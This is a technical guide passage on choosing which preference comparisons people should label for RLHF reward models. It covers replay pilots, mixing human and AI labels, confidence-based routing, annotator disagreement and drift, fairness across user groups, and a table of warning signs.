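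Asghari and colleagues used the labels mainly to improve a reward model, which then scored many more responses. In their online method, which the information-directed method closely follows, annotators labelled only a quarter of the pairs that trained the policy. The rest contrasted high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and needed no further labels. Annotators could therefore label uncertain pairs while the policy learned mostly from clear contrasts. Every response also came from the current policy, so the selection rule couldn't end up favouring responses from weaker models. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits InfoMax's respectable reward-model score.

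Targeted selection also has more room to improve on random selection when it can pick any of 120 fresh pairs for a prompt than when it ranks a few existing pairs. The extra pairs help only if they differ in what a label would reveal, as the poor result with the 15 largest models suggests.

Finally, the simulated annotators in these experiments were unusually favourable to targeted selection. Each was a single model with fixed standards, and in several studies the same model also judged the result. Human annotators disagree with one another and make mistakes, and an acquisition rule that selects for surprising answers may collect more disputed and mistaken labels.

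Targeted selection is therefore most promising for a programme that trains a separate reward model, generates many responses per prompt from the current policy, and updates both models often. The programme should already have confirmed on an audit set that its uncertainty signal predicts errors. High label prices strengthen the case because the extra computing is cheap by comparison. For a programme that uses DPO, wide-gap selection is worth trying if the responses vary greatly in quality, but the programme should first check whether it can create the same contrast without human labels.

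The case for targeted selection is weakest when a single strong policy writes only two or three similar responses per prompt, or when annotators often disagree. Random comparisons from the current policy are the better default in those situations.

### A cheap pilot

A team can compare a selection rule with random choice on labels it already has, using Gleave and Irving's replay method. In the 20,000-label example, the first round supplies 4,000 training labels on randomly chosen prompts. The pilot has five steps:

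1. Set aside 800 of the labels for testing.
2. Train an ensemble on 1,000 of the remaining 3,200 and hide the other 2,200.
3. Let the rule choose 1,000 of the hidden labels in four batches of 250, retraining the ensemble after each batch. Separately, draw 1,000 at random.
4. Train one reward model on the first 1,000 labels plus the selected ones, and another on the first 1,000 plus the random ones. Start both from the same checkpoint.
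5. Compare how often each agrees with people on the 800 test labels.

The team repeats this five times, setting aside a different fifth of the labels each time, so that it tests on every label once. It should fix the rule and its settings beforehand.

Suppose each doubling of the labels adds 3 points of agreement, as in the earlier invented example. If a selected label is worth two random ones, the selected set is worth 3,000 labels and the random set 2,000, so the expected difference is 3 × log₂(3,000/2,000), or about 1.8 points. If the two reward models choose different responses on 15% of comparisons, 4,000 test comparisons give a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and the pilot would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That chance falls to about 35% if a selected label is worth only 1.5 random ones. These figures are slightly optimistic because they leave out chance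 variation in training, which the team can reduce by averaging several runs.

The pilot takes computing time but no new labels. Its main weakness is the small pool. The rule has to take nearly half of the hidden comparisons, whereas in a real round it might choose 2,000 from 20,000, so the pilot probably understates how much a good rule can help. It also can't test a rule that picks two responses from 16, because people have labelled only one pair for each prompt. Finding a clear gain is therefore more informative than failing to find one.

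If the programme uses DPO, the team should train one policy on each set of 2,000 pairs and ask people to compare the two policies' responses, instead of testing agreement with people. At $5.82 each, 400 comparisons would cost about $2,300 and give about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%.

A live test during the second round could easily miss a real advantage from selection. Suppose the team adds 1,000 selected labels to one copy of the reward model's training data and 1,000 random labels to another. At a carry-over of 0.5, the first round's 4,000 labels are worth 2,000 new ones. If selected labels are worth twice as much as random ones, the two copies have the equivalent of 4,000 and 3,000 labels, and the expected difference is 1.2 points. An audit of 400 comparisons would have a margin of error of about 3 points, even if the two models differed on only 10% of them.

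The team should therefore use the replay to decide how to divide the second round's 2,000 training labels. If the selected set is ahead by more than the margin of error, a split of 1,400 targeted and 600 random labels is a reasonable next step. Otherwise, the team should choose all 2,000 at random from the current policy's responses. Those labels represent the pool without weighting, and the team can use them for a larger replay before the third round.

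## Splitting the work between human and AI labellers

Most of the pool stays unlabelled by people, whichever rule picks their comparisons. An AI labeller can judge each remaining comparison for a cent or two, and the reward model can train on both kinds of label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the others. The paper's own method chooses human labels partly by whose preferences the AI labels misrepresent. A team with 20,000 human labels could add 100,000 AI labels for $1,000 to $2,000, and five-sixths of its labels would then be AI labels.

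### When AI labels outvote human ones

Unless the team changes the weights, every label counts equally in reward-model training. Suppose the reward model can't tell the comparisons of a certain kind apart, for example those between a concise answer and a padded one. Its loss is then lowest when its predicted probability matches the overall share of labels:

p = (α·n_h·h + n_a·a) / (α·n_h + n_a)

Suppose 100 human labels favour the concise answer 80% of the time and 1,900 AI labels favour it 20% of the time. Across all 2,000 labels, the concise answer is favoured 23% of the time. Counting each human label four times raises that share only to 30%, and reaching 50% takes a weight of 19. Removing the AI labels for this kind of comparison raises it to 80%.

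Random errors do much less harm to anchoring than mistakes the AI labeller makes repeatedly. If the AI labeller shared people's preferences but flipped one label in ten at random, its labels would favour the concise answer 74% of the time, and the reward model would still score that answer higher.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, of which fewer than a million came from the stage that involved people. Human labels were a small part of the training data, so to make much difference they had to guide the AI labelling. In each of eight iterations, the researchers tested the current reward model on human-labelled comparisons and, for each one it got wrong, looked for up to eight similar unlabelled comparisons. AI labellers then judged these, with similar human-labelled comparisons in the prompt as examples.

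In a test of one iteration, filtering new data with AI labellers alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the AI labellers human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. A small number of human labels can therefore help a lot if they change the AI labellers' decisions.

In the later, fully automatic stage, one filter kept every comparison whose existing label matched the reward model's preference, without human review, so a mistake shared by the label and the reward model would get through. A second, stricter filter also used a reward model trained only on human-verified data, and the agreement rate on the comparisons it kept was 86%. Some of the other 14% is probably ordinary disagreement between people, but a reward model trained on millions of such labels could learn any pattern in them.

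### Correcting the labels that look wrong

*RLTHF* uses the reward model itself to find AI labels that people should correct. The researchers tested the method on 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. It works on a random quarter of a dataset, in these steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following a description of the task and the criteria for a good response.
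2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same comparisons. The gap for each one is the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.
3. The program sorts the comparisons by gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits a strong pattern in the data. A small or negative gap means that the label fits no clear pattern or contradicts one.
4. At the very bottom, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. People start labelling at the edge of that region and cover 4% of the working set.
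5. The next training set contains each human label four times, plus the AI labels with large gaps. The program leaves out AI labels near the point where the gaps fall off sharply, and leaves out fewer of them in later iterations.
6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the process returns to step 3.

After about five iterations, the distribution of gaps looked much like the one from full human labelling. The main results used about 9,700 human labels for dialogue (6% of the data) and about 6,500 for summaries (7%). Each iteration covers 1% of the full dataset, which implies six or seven iterations. Reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries.

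The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset, and the researchers trained a policy on the new labels with DPO. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy to a model trained only to imitate example answers.

| Labels used to train the policy | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
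| GPT-4o, plus targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Repeating the human labels and dropping doubtful AI ones made a large difference. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five iterations raised accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. As the formula for p would predict, the same number of human labels with neither step raised accuracy to only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

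The experiment overstates the method's benefit, though, because it used existing labels from the public datasets instead of new annotators. The researchers had first trained a reward model on all of these "human" labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. With the original labels, people disagree too often for any reward model to reach 89.6%. The cleaning also removed much of the noise from the hard cases that the method sends to people, so a programme with real annotators should expect a smaller gain from 6% of the labels. The responses also stayed the same throughout, so the result is only weak evidence about anchoring across policy updates.

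A more basic problem is that the method trusts labels that fit a strong pattern, even when the pattern is wrong. If GPT-4o always prefers the more confident of two medical answers, the reward model learns that preference and gives those labels large gaps. These labels then enter every later training set. As a safeguard, the researchers showed people a random sample of less than 0.1% of the data from the trusted region. In a working set of 40,000, that is fewer than 40 comparisons. This sample would expose an AI labeller that had misunderstood the task, but if 2% of the trusted labels were wrong, 40 checks would find no error 45% of the time.

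### Routing comparisons to people or to a model

A team can also decide whether a human or an AI labels a comparison before training anything on it. The simplest way is to decide by topic. In the Skywork project, labels from AI alone matched human judgement on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones, while ordinary human annotation reached 81% and 76%. The AI labellers were further behind on subjective comparisons, so there is more reason to use human labels there.

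Routing by the AI labeller's confidence is more precise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that matched the most common one. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%.

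When the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the human vote instead. This affected 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. The method also required an average of 5.5 human ratings per sentence.

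Better human work could not fix most of the remaining errors, because they were on sentences the AI rater was confident about. Judging from the figures, the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of those 1,638 sentences, while the human vote was wrong on about 80 of the other 280. When people also saw search results and quotations that the AI rater had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, and three-quarters of the errors left were on sentences the AI rater was confident about.

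HyPER, a router that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates the whole mix of human and AI labels instead of one comparison at a time. The researchers started with about 10,000 comparisons that had both human and AI labels. They trained reward models on many different mixes of the two, then fitted a second model to predict a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of comparison that people labelled. The router searches for the mix with the highest predicted score. Suppose the predicted score is 70 with AI labels only, 71 if people label 2,000 casual conversations and 73 if they label 2,000 medical questions. The router would then send people the medical questions. Predicting the score is more useful than measuring confidence in each label, because a doubtful label may make no difference to the reward model.

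This method needs a large set of comparisons labelled by both humans and AI, which would use half the budget in the 20,000-label example unless an existing dataset is close enough. The search also tends to pick mixes whose scores the predictor overestimates. Over several rounds, the bigger concern is that the predictor learns from old responses and a fixed benchmark, but different comparisons may need human labels after a policy update. A team could fit the predictor to agreement on the latest audit set instead, though 400 labels would rarely be enough to distinguish mixes that differ by a point or two.

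### Paying for full answers or for quick preferences

Human judgements also vary in price. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers items for which two AI models have each estimated some quantity, such as a message's politeness on a scale from 1 to 25. The team can pay a person to find the true score, or pay less for a judgement of which AI estimate is closer to it. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, divides the budget between the two.

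It starts with a batch of items that have true scores and uses them to estimate how much each kind of judgement would reduce the uncertainty of the final result, given an item's features and the two AI estimates. It then assigns every other item probabilities of getting a true score, only a preference, or neither. These probabilities minimise the variance of the final estimate while keeping the expected cost within the budget. The final estimate combines all three groups and corrects for the items' unequal probabilities, an approach similar to prediction-powered inference.

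If the odds are the same for all items, some money should go to preferences whenever

(price of a true score) / (price of a preference) > (information from a true score) / (information from a preference)

where information means what the judgement adds to the AI estimates. Suppose a true score costs $50 and adds eight units, and a preference costs $5 and adds two. The price ratio is 10 and the information ratio is 4, so preferences are worth buying. They can't replace true scores completely. As long as true scores contain something that preferences don't, the variance grows without limit as their share approaches zero. Two AI estimates may both be far too high, and learning which is closer doesn't reveal by how much.

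In a test on 5,512 online requests, the method gave narrower intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and the intervals covered the right value about as often as they should. However, Dong and colleagues simulated the preferences from the true scores, so the test did not include the mistakes people make in quick judgements. They also used the labels to estimate a statistic, the relationship between hedging words and politeness, rather than to train a model.

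For ordinary preference labels, if two AI labellers disagree about which response is better, asking a person which labeller is right is the same as asking which response is better. If the labellers agree, the question has no useful answer. Asking a person to choose between labellers is more promising for graded judgements that take an expert a long time, such as scoring a legal memo.

### How confidence misleads the choice

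A model's confidence is a poor guide when the model is also learning from its own answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) studied this on mathematics problems, where a label is the correct answer and a program can check responses against it. For unlabelled problems, they sampled several answers from the policy and treated the most common one as correct. Training on these substitute labels alone improved the policy at first and then made it collapse. The policy learned to repeat its common mistakes, which made the substitute labels less accurate, and training on those labels reinforced the mistakes.

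The researchers then obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for policies of three sizes.

| Problems with a correct answer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the spread of the policy's answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, chosen by the probability of its responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
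| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Using the policy's own uncertainty to choose which answers to buy worked no better than choosing at random. Neither method did much better than buying nothing, partly because the wrong substitute answers stayed in the training data. The policies did better when the researchers trained them only on the bought answers.

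Confident mistakes are so harmful because the policy's update depends on each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses say 12 and one says 15, and the correct answer is 15. If 12 is used as the substitute answer, the seven wrong responses each get an advantage of 0.38 and the right one gets −2.65. The correct answer would reverse the signs, so the substitute pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. But because the responses are nearly unanimous, a rule that selects uncertain problems for human labelling would skip this one.

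Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between these two sets of advantages, which is 5.66 here, the largest possible with eight responses. If none of the eight responses were right, the distance would be 2.83, because the correct answer would only cancel the bad update. The distance can't be calculated before buying the answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the most common answer is right, from signals such as the policy's internal state, the length of the responses and how the answers divide. CARE keeps the cases that look most reliable and gives less weight to the less certain ones. A second classifier estimates the distance for the other cases, and CARE buys answers where that estimate is highest and drops the rest from training.

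Dropping doubtful cases is the easiest part to apply to preference labels, and it is consistent with the results on filtered AI labels above. The classifiers are harder to transfer because they were trained on answers known to be correct, while a human preference label is one person's opinion. As with every router here, mistakes on cases the first classifier marked as reliable are also rarely caught, because each new batch of bought answers comes from cases it marked as unreliable.

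### Random checks on confident labels

The only dependable way to find an AI labeller's confident mistakes is to have people label a random sample of the comparisons that the system would not have sent them. Suppose the AI labeller is confident about 100,000 comparisons and wrong on 2% of them. If the system sends people only the comparisons the AI is unsure about, they will see none of those 2,000 wrong labels. If people also check 1,000 of the 100,000 at random, they will find about 20.

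At $5.82 per label, the checks cost $5,820, or $291 for each mistake found. Correcting those 20 labels barely improves the dataset, since about 1,980 wrong ones remain. The checks are useful because they let the team estimate the error rate across the whole dataset. Twenty errors in 1,000 labels put the true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 wrong labels.

The team should then read the 20 cases for something they share. Suppose 15 of them involve an answer with invented references, and such answers appear in 50 of the 1,000 checked comparisons. The AI labeller is wrong on about 30% of this group, which probably includes about 5,000 comparisons in the full set. The team could label another 100 of them to estimate the rate to within about 9 percentage points. It can then remove the group's AI labels from training, which requires no more human labels, or rewrite the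 AI labeller's instructions and test it again on a fresh sample. If the 20 cases have nothing in common, the errors may be close to random, and a 2% rate of random errors is tolerable.

If annotators differ from the majority view on 10% of these comparisons, they will contradict about 98 correct AI labels as well as 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Collecting two more human labels on each of the 116 disputed comparisons, 232 in total, helps separate the wrong AI labels from the correct ones. If the annotators make their mistakes independently, all three will contradict the AI labeller on about 15 of the wrong labels and only about one of the correct ones.

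Annotators should not see the AI labeller's verdict. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's reasoning and judgement, the raters did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict did not cause this harm, and they helped when the AI was right. Once the raters had more practice, this benefit disappeared, and seeing the full AI output, including its confidence, made them less accurate overall. Looking things up can still be worth the time. In the Skywork project, human filtering raised the benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. A search engine is safer than an AI assistant for checking an AI labeller, because the assistant may make the same mistake as the labeller.

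From the second round on, a programme that follows the earlier plan already buys human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons per round, for audits and training. If the AI labeller labels the same comparisons, the team can check its labels against the human ones at almost no extra cost. An AI labeller that is confident on 80% of comparisons would give the team 800 checks on confident labels in each round.

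These checks have to continue while the policy is changing, because training increases the share of responses that exploit the AI labeller's mistakes. With 1,000 checks on confident labels per round, a rise from 20 errors to 35 would be just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The checks can still miss rare mistakes. A mistake that affects one label in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 checks. As with audits, high-stakes topics need their own random sample.

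## Noisy answers and skewed samples

Acquisition rules and uncertain AI labellers both send people the comparisons that are hard for models, and these are often hard for people too. The two responses may be almost equally good, the prompt may be too vague, or the answer may depend on the annotator's values. Annotators work more slowly on these comparisons and contradict themselves and one another more often.

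Suppose 80% of the comparisons in a pool are clear and the rest are near-ties. A label matches the majority view 90% of the time on clear comparisons and 55% of the time on near-ties. In a random sample, 83% of labels match the majority. If an acquisition rule fills 70% of a batch with near-ties, only about 66% of labels match the majority.

### Simulated mistakes, ties and skips

B-Pref, the robot benchmark that also compared labelling schedules, includes several kinds of imperfect simulated annotator. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the comparison. Another chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close comparisons. A third declares a tie when the two clips' rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy typically earns in a clip of that length. A fourth skips a comparison when both clips earn less than that amount.

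Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers did much more harm than missing ones. The two learning methods they tested performed well with ties and skips but often poorly with either kind of wrong answer. On the hardest walking task, ties and skips even gave better results than an annotator who always picked the better clip. Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with 95% to allow for errors, barely helped.

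A tie helps by training the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. Suppose the model gives response A a 90% chance of being preferred, but people are evenly split. A tie has a target of 50%, so it corrects the prediction downward by 40 points. If the annotator has to choose, the correction is either 90 points downward or 10 points upward, with equal probability. The average correction is the same, but each label is much noisier.

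A selection rule can also work well despite producing many ties. With 2,000 labels on the same task, selecting by uncertainty produced more ties than the other rules but trained better policies. However, the simulated annotator recognised every tie exactly and at no cost.

### When people cannot see the difference

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, asked real people to compare clips of simulated robots. Their program chose the pairs of clips on which an ensemble disagreed most, and they report that such pairs "often look identical to humans". A difference in joint positions that is too small for a person to see can still make the ensemble's predictions differ.

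The researchers let users skip comparisons, selected more pairs at random, and trained the policy for longer between labelling sessions. They also pretrained the reward model on related tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, this made the questions easier, probably because the robot began to handle objects and its behaviours became easier to tell apart. One expert user supplied the labels for the main experiment. In another test, four users each gave 48 answers per policy, and performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers matched the task's true reward. Four users are too few to establish 75% as a general threshold.

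Skips use up annotators' time, so Hejna and Sadigh counted them against the label budget.

Skips can also inflate the agreement measured in an audit. Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 80% of clear comparisons and 50% of near-ties, and near-ties make up a fifth of the audit set. Overall agreement is 74%. If annotators skip half the near-ties, measured agreement rises to 77% even though the reward model is the same. Annotators in an audit should therefore be able to mark a tie, but still say which response they lean towards. The team can use the tie label when the comparison later enters the training data.

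### Telling a hard question from a contested one

Two annotators may disagree because neither has a firm view or because both have firm but opposite views. To tell these cases apart, the team needs a label from a second person and a repeat label from the first.

Let θ be the probability that a particular person chooses response A, and let μ be its average across people. The same person gives the same answer twice with an average probability of 1 − 2μ + 2E[θ²], while two different people agree with probability 1 − 2μ + 2μ². Subtracting the second from the first gives

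(repeat agreement) − (agreement between people) = 2 × Var(θ)

The difference between how often people repeat their own answer and how often two people agree measures how much people's stable preferences vary. Suppose a team takes 100 comparisons of one type and collects a second label from the same person and another from a different person. If repeats match 55% of the time and different people agree 52% of the time, most of these comparisons are near-ties. If the figures are 88% and 54%, people hold stable but opposing views. The margin of error on the difference is 12 to 14 points, so this test works for types of comparison but not for single ones. Repeats should come days or weeks later, hidden among new items, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

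People contradict themselves often enough for this to matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, when the same person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the identical item. In 25 of them, the content gave no real basis for a preference. In 14, the person could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way, as with a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Four ratings looked careless or confused, and one seemed to reflect a real view that had not yet settled.

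Removing inconsistent annotators to reduce noise can also change what the labels represent. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

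Giving annotators the same comparison twice also can't show that they are applying different criteria. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may always take it to mean supportive. Both will answer consistently, so the team has to ask them for their reasons. Such differences may be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in preference datasets to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, rather than to simple noise.

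| Pattern in the labels | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats vary and the responses are much alike | Near-tie | Record a tie and select fewer such pairs |
| Repeats vary and annotators can't tell what the user wanted | Unclear prompt | Rewrite the guidelines for such prompts, or skip them |
| Repeats vary and the facts are hard to check | Lack of time or expertise | Send the comparison to a specialist |
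| Repeats match, people differ, and their reasons show different criteria | Unclear guidelines | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel |
| Repeats match, people differ, and they apply the same criteria | Contested question | Keep the spread of answers |

Rewriting the guidelines is usually better than rewriting the prompt, because users will still send the policy vague prompts after release. For instance, the guidelines could specify when annotators should prefer a response that asks what the user meant.

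To preserve disagreement in the labels, the team can train the reward model on every label instead of the majority vote. Three labels for A and two for B have the same effect as a 60% target probability for A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. But a policy trained to maximise the score will still favour A, so its answers may omit the minority view even though the reward model reflects it. To avoid that, the policy would need to give different users different answers or present both views.

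### Outliers and odd prompts

Choosing difficult comparisons also makes the training set unlike the pool, and some of these comparisons teach the model very little. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of selection methods failed to beat random choice. The methods kept picking groups of examples the models could not learn, such as questions that required reading text in an image or knowing outside facts. Selection became more efficient as the researchers removed these groups from the pool.

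A preference dataset could have a similar problem with prompts about an attached file that isn't in the reward model's input. The team can check a suspect group of prompts by training the reward model with and without half of the group's labels and testing on the other half. If the extra labels make no difference, the group should get no more of the labeling budget than its share of the prompt pool.

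Selection can also reverse a pattern found in the full pool. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in the pool. The reward model already predicts most of these wins, so an uncertainty rule picks cases where length and quality conflict, and the longer response wins only 45% of those. A small reward model trained mainly on the selected labels could learn to penalise length. The random share of each batch and weighting labels inversely to their chance of selection both limit this effect.

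### Whose preferences the budget serves

A selection rule also divides the budget among people, usually without anyone deciding how. Ding and colleagues make this division explicit in a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). It assumes that the team has a profile of each person, which an AI labeller uses to predict that person's choices. The team then spends the budget on real answers to replace some of the predictions.

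Each person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A real answer has an error of zero. If the AI labeller gives response A a 90% chance and the person prefers B, the squared error is 0.81. WAPA chooses labels to maximise

J = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is a weight that the team sets, and ε is a small constant (0.5 in the main experiments). With ρ at 1, only the weighted average matters. Lower values of ρ favour people whose preferences the labels represent badly.

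The true error is unknown before the person answers, so WAPA estimates it from the average prediction q of three larger models. If the AI labeller predicts p, the expected error is

s = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.3, this comes to 0.57. When both are 0.5, it is only 0.25, although the labeller is least certain there. WAPA can therefore find confident mistakes that a rule based on the labeller's own uncertainty would miss.

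The method picks labels one at a time, each time choosing the label that increases J most and then updating that person's utility. The increase is roughly proportional to s × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1). With ρ at −5, the same reduction in error counts about 59% more for someone at a utility of 0.75 than for someone at 0.85. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best selection for the estimated errors, but not for the true ones.

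The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of invented people whose preferences came from a language model. The African collection has 77 people with 612 comparisons each. The table shows utility as a percentage after each rule had selected 20% of the labels, with equal weights and ρ set to 1.

| Selection rule | Everyone | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
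| Entropy of the AI labeller's prediction | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Disagreement among the three larger models | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |

Selecting by entropy gave a higher average than random selection but did no better for the worst-served tenth. The pattern was similar in the other three main collections. WAPA's advantage came mostly from the (p − q)² term, which finds comparisons where the larger models' predictions contradict the labeller's choice.

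The researchers also gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. With ρ at 1, more than a third of the budget went to this group. Its utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while average utility fell both overall and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 returned some labels to other people and cut the group's gain to about 4 points.

Giving extra weight to the people who seemed worst off at the start did not reliably help those who were worst off at the end. When the tenth of people with the lowest estimated utility got extra weight, they gained 3.3 to 3.8 points, but other people took their place at the bottom, and the final worst-served tenth did slightly worse than under equal weights.

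The choice of whom to favour had much less effect on trained policies. Ding and colleagues trained policies on the mixture of bought and predicted labels. On the two collections where they tried four settings of the weights and ρ, the resulting policies differed by at most 0.13 points of utility for the people in the training data. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that buying every label would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for entropy, but the full improvement was less than two points. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the full improvement was over six points, and WAPA recovered only 28% to 33% of it.

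They repeated the selection step, without training a policy, on survey answers from 3,130 real Americans. WAPA again had the highest average utility. Selecting by entropy did slightly worse than random choice in three of the four regions when everyone had equal weight.

Thirteen raters also ranked the policies' written answers. WAPA's answers had nearly the same average rank as the fully labelled policy's, though the fully labelled policy came first more often. The raters judged whether an answer suited a described person, not whether they liked it themselves.

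The method underestimates the error for a group when all the models make the same wrong prediction about it. Suppose the labeller and the larger models all give A a 90% chance, but people in the group choose A only 20% of the time. The estimated error is 0.09 but the true error is 0.65, so the group gets too few labels. Collecting a minimum number of random labels from each group would reveal the mistake.

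A team can also collect too many labels from one group if it trains a single reward model that receives no information about the user. Suppose a tenth of users prefer blunt answers 80% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. The overall share is 35%. If the small group supplies a third of the labels, the reward model learns a share of about 47%. The team can restore 35% by weighting the labels, but serving both groups well requires a model that receives information about the user, as Ding's does.

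### When the annotators' standards change

Agreement between the reward model and annotators can fall because the annotators' judgments have changed. New annotators join, experienced ones become stricter or more tired, and the team revises its guidelines. An audit would show the same fall if the policy had moved away from the training data instead.

Attention checks do not reliably catch changes in an annotator's accuracy during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images with ten checks mixed in. One annotator who passed eight of the ten was almost perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half, and then partly recovered.

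A few repeats can miss a change too. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One gave the same label on 67 of 80 hidden repeats, and the few changes into and out of "annoying" were consistent with chance. Yet this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on the 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

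The remedy is to have annotators relabel a fixed set of old comparisons in every round. In the 20,000-label example, the team could set aside 200 random comparisons from the first audit, keep them out of training permanently, and mix them unmarked into each later batch. Four rounds of relabelling take 800 labels, or 4% of the budget, which could come from the reserve.

The prompts and responses in this set never change, so the team can also keep the first reward model unchanged and compare its agreement with the old and new labels. If it agreed with 75% of the labels in the first round and 66% in the fourth, the drop must come from the labels, because nothing else changed. The margin of error on that drop is about 7 points if a quarter of the labels differ between the two rounds. If agreement holds steady on the fixed set but falls on current responses, the policy or the prompts are the more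 likely cause.

The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. Suppose 50 of the 200 labels have changed, 33 towards the shorter response and 17 towards the longer. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time, so annotators have probably become less tolerant of length. Sending part of the set back to its original annotators shows whether they have changed or newcomers apply different standards.

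When the team revises its guidelines, it should have the fixed set labelled under both versions in the same week. This separates the effect of the new rules from gradual drift and shows which old training labels are out of date. If the labels differ mostly on medical prompts, and 400 of the first 4,000 training labels are for medical prompts, the team can relabel or drop those 400 and keep the rest.

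### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and skips become more common | The acquisition rule favours near-ties, or the policy's responses have become more alike | Compare the targeted and random parts of the batch. A rise in both points to the policy. |
| Audit agreement and skips rise together | Annotators are skipping the hard cases | Ask for a leaning on every skipped case and recalculate |
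| Annotators take longer and contradict themselves more | Unclear prompts, or questions beyond their expertise | Read 50 of the slowest cases and have a specialist label them |
| People disagree more, but their own repeats still match | Contested questions or different readings of the guidelines | Ask both sides for their reasons |
| One kind of prompt keeps attracting labels and its error rate stays the same | Outliers that the reward model can't learn | Train with and without half of those labels |
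| Overall agreement is steady but falls for one group | Too few labels from that group, or confident errors about it | Label a random sample from that group |
| Agreement falls on both current responses and the fixed old set | Annotators' standards or the guidelines have changed | Look at the direction of the changed labels and compare original annotators with new ones |
| Agreement falls on current responses only | The policy or the prompts have changed | Have people compare the previous policy's responses to current prompts |
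| The reward model agrees more with the AI labeller and less with people | The two models share an error | Have people label random cases on which both models are confident |
| The reward model's score rises but people do not prefer the new policy | Overoptimisation | Repeat the comparison with the previous policy on fresh prompts, and look for changes in length and format |
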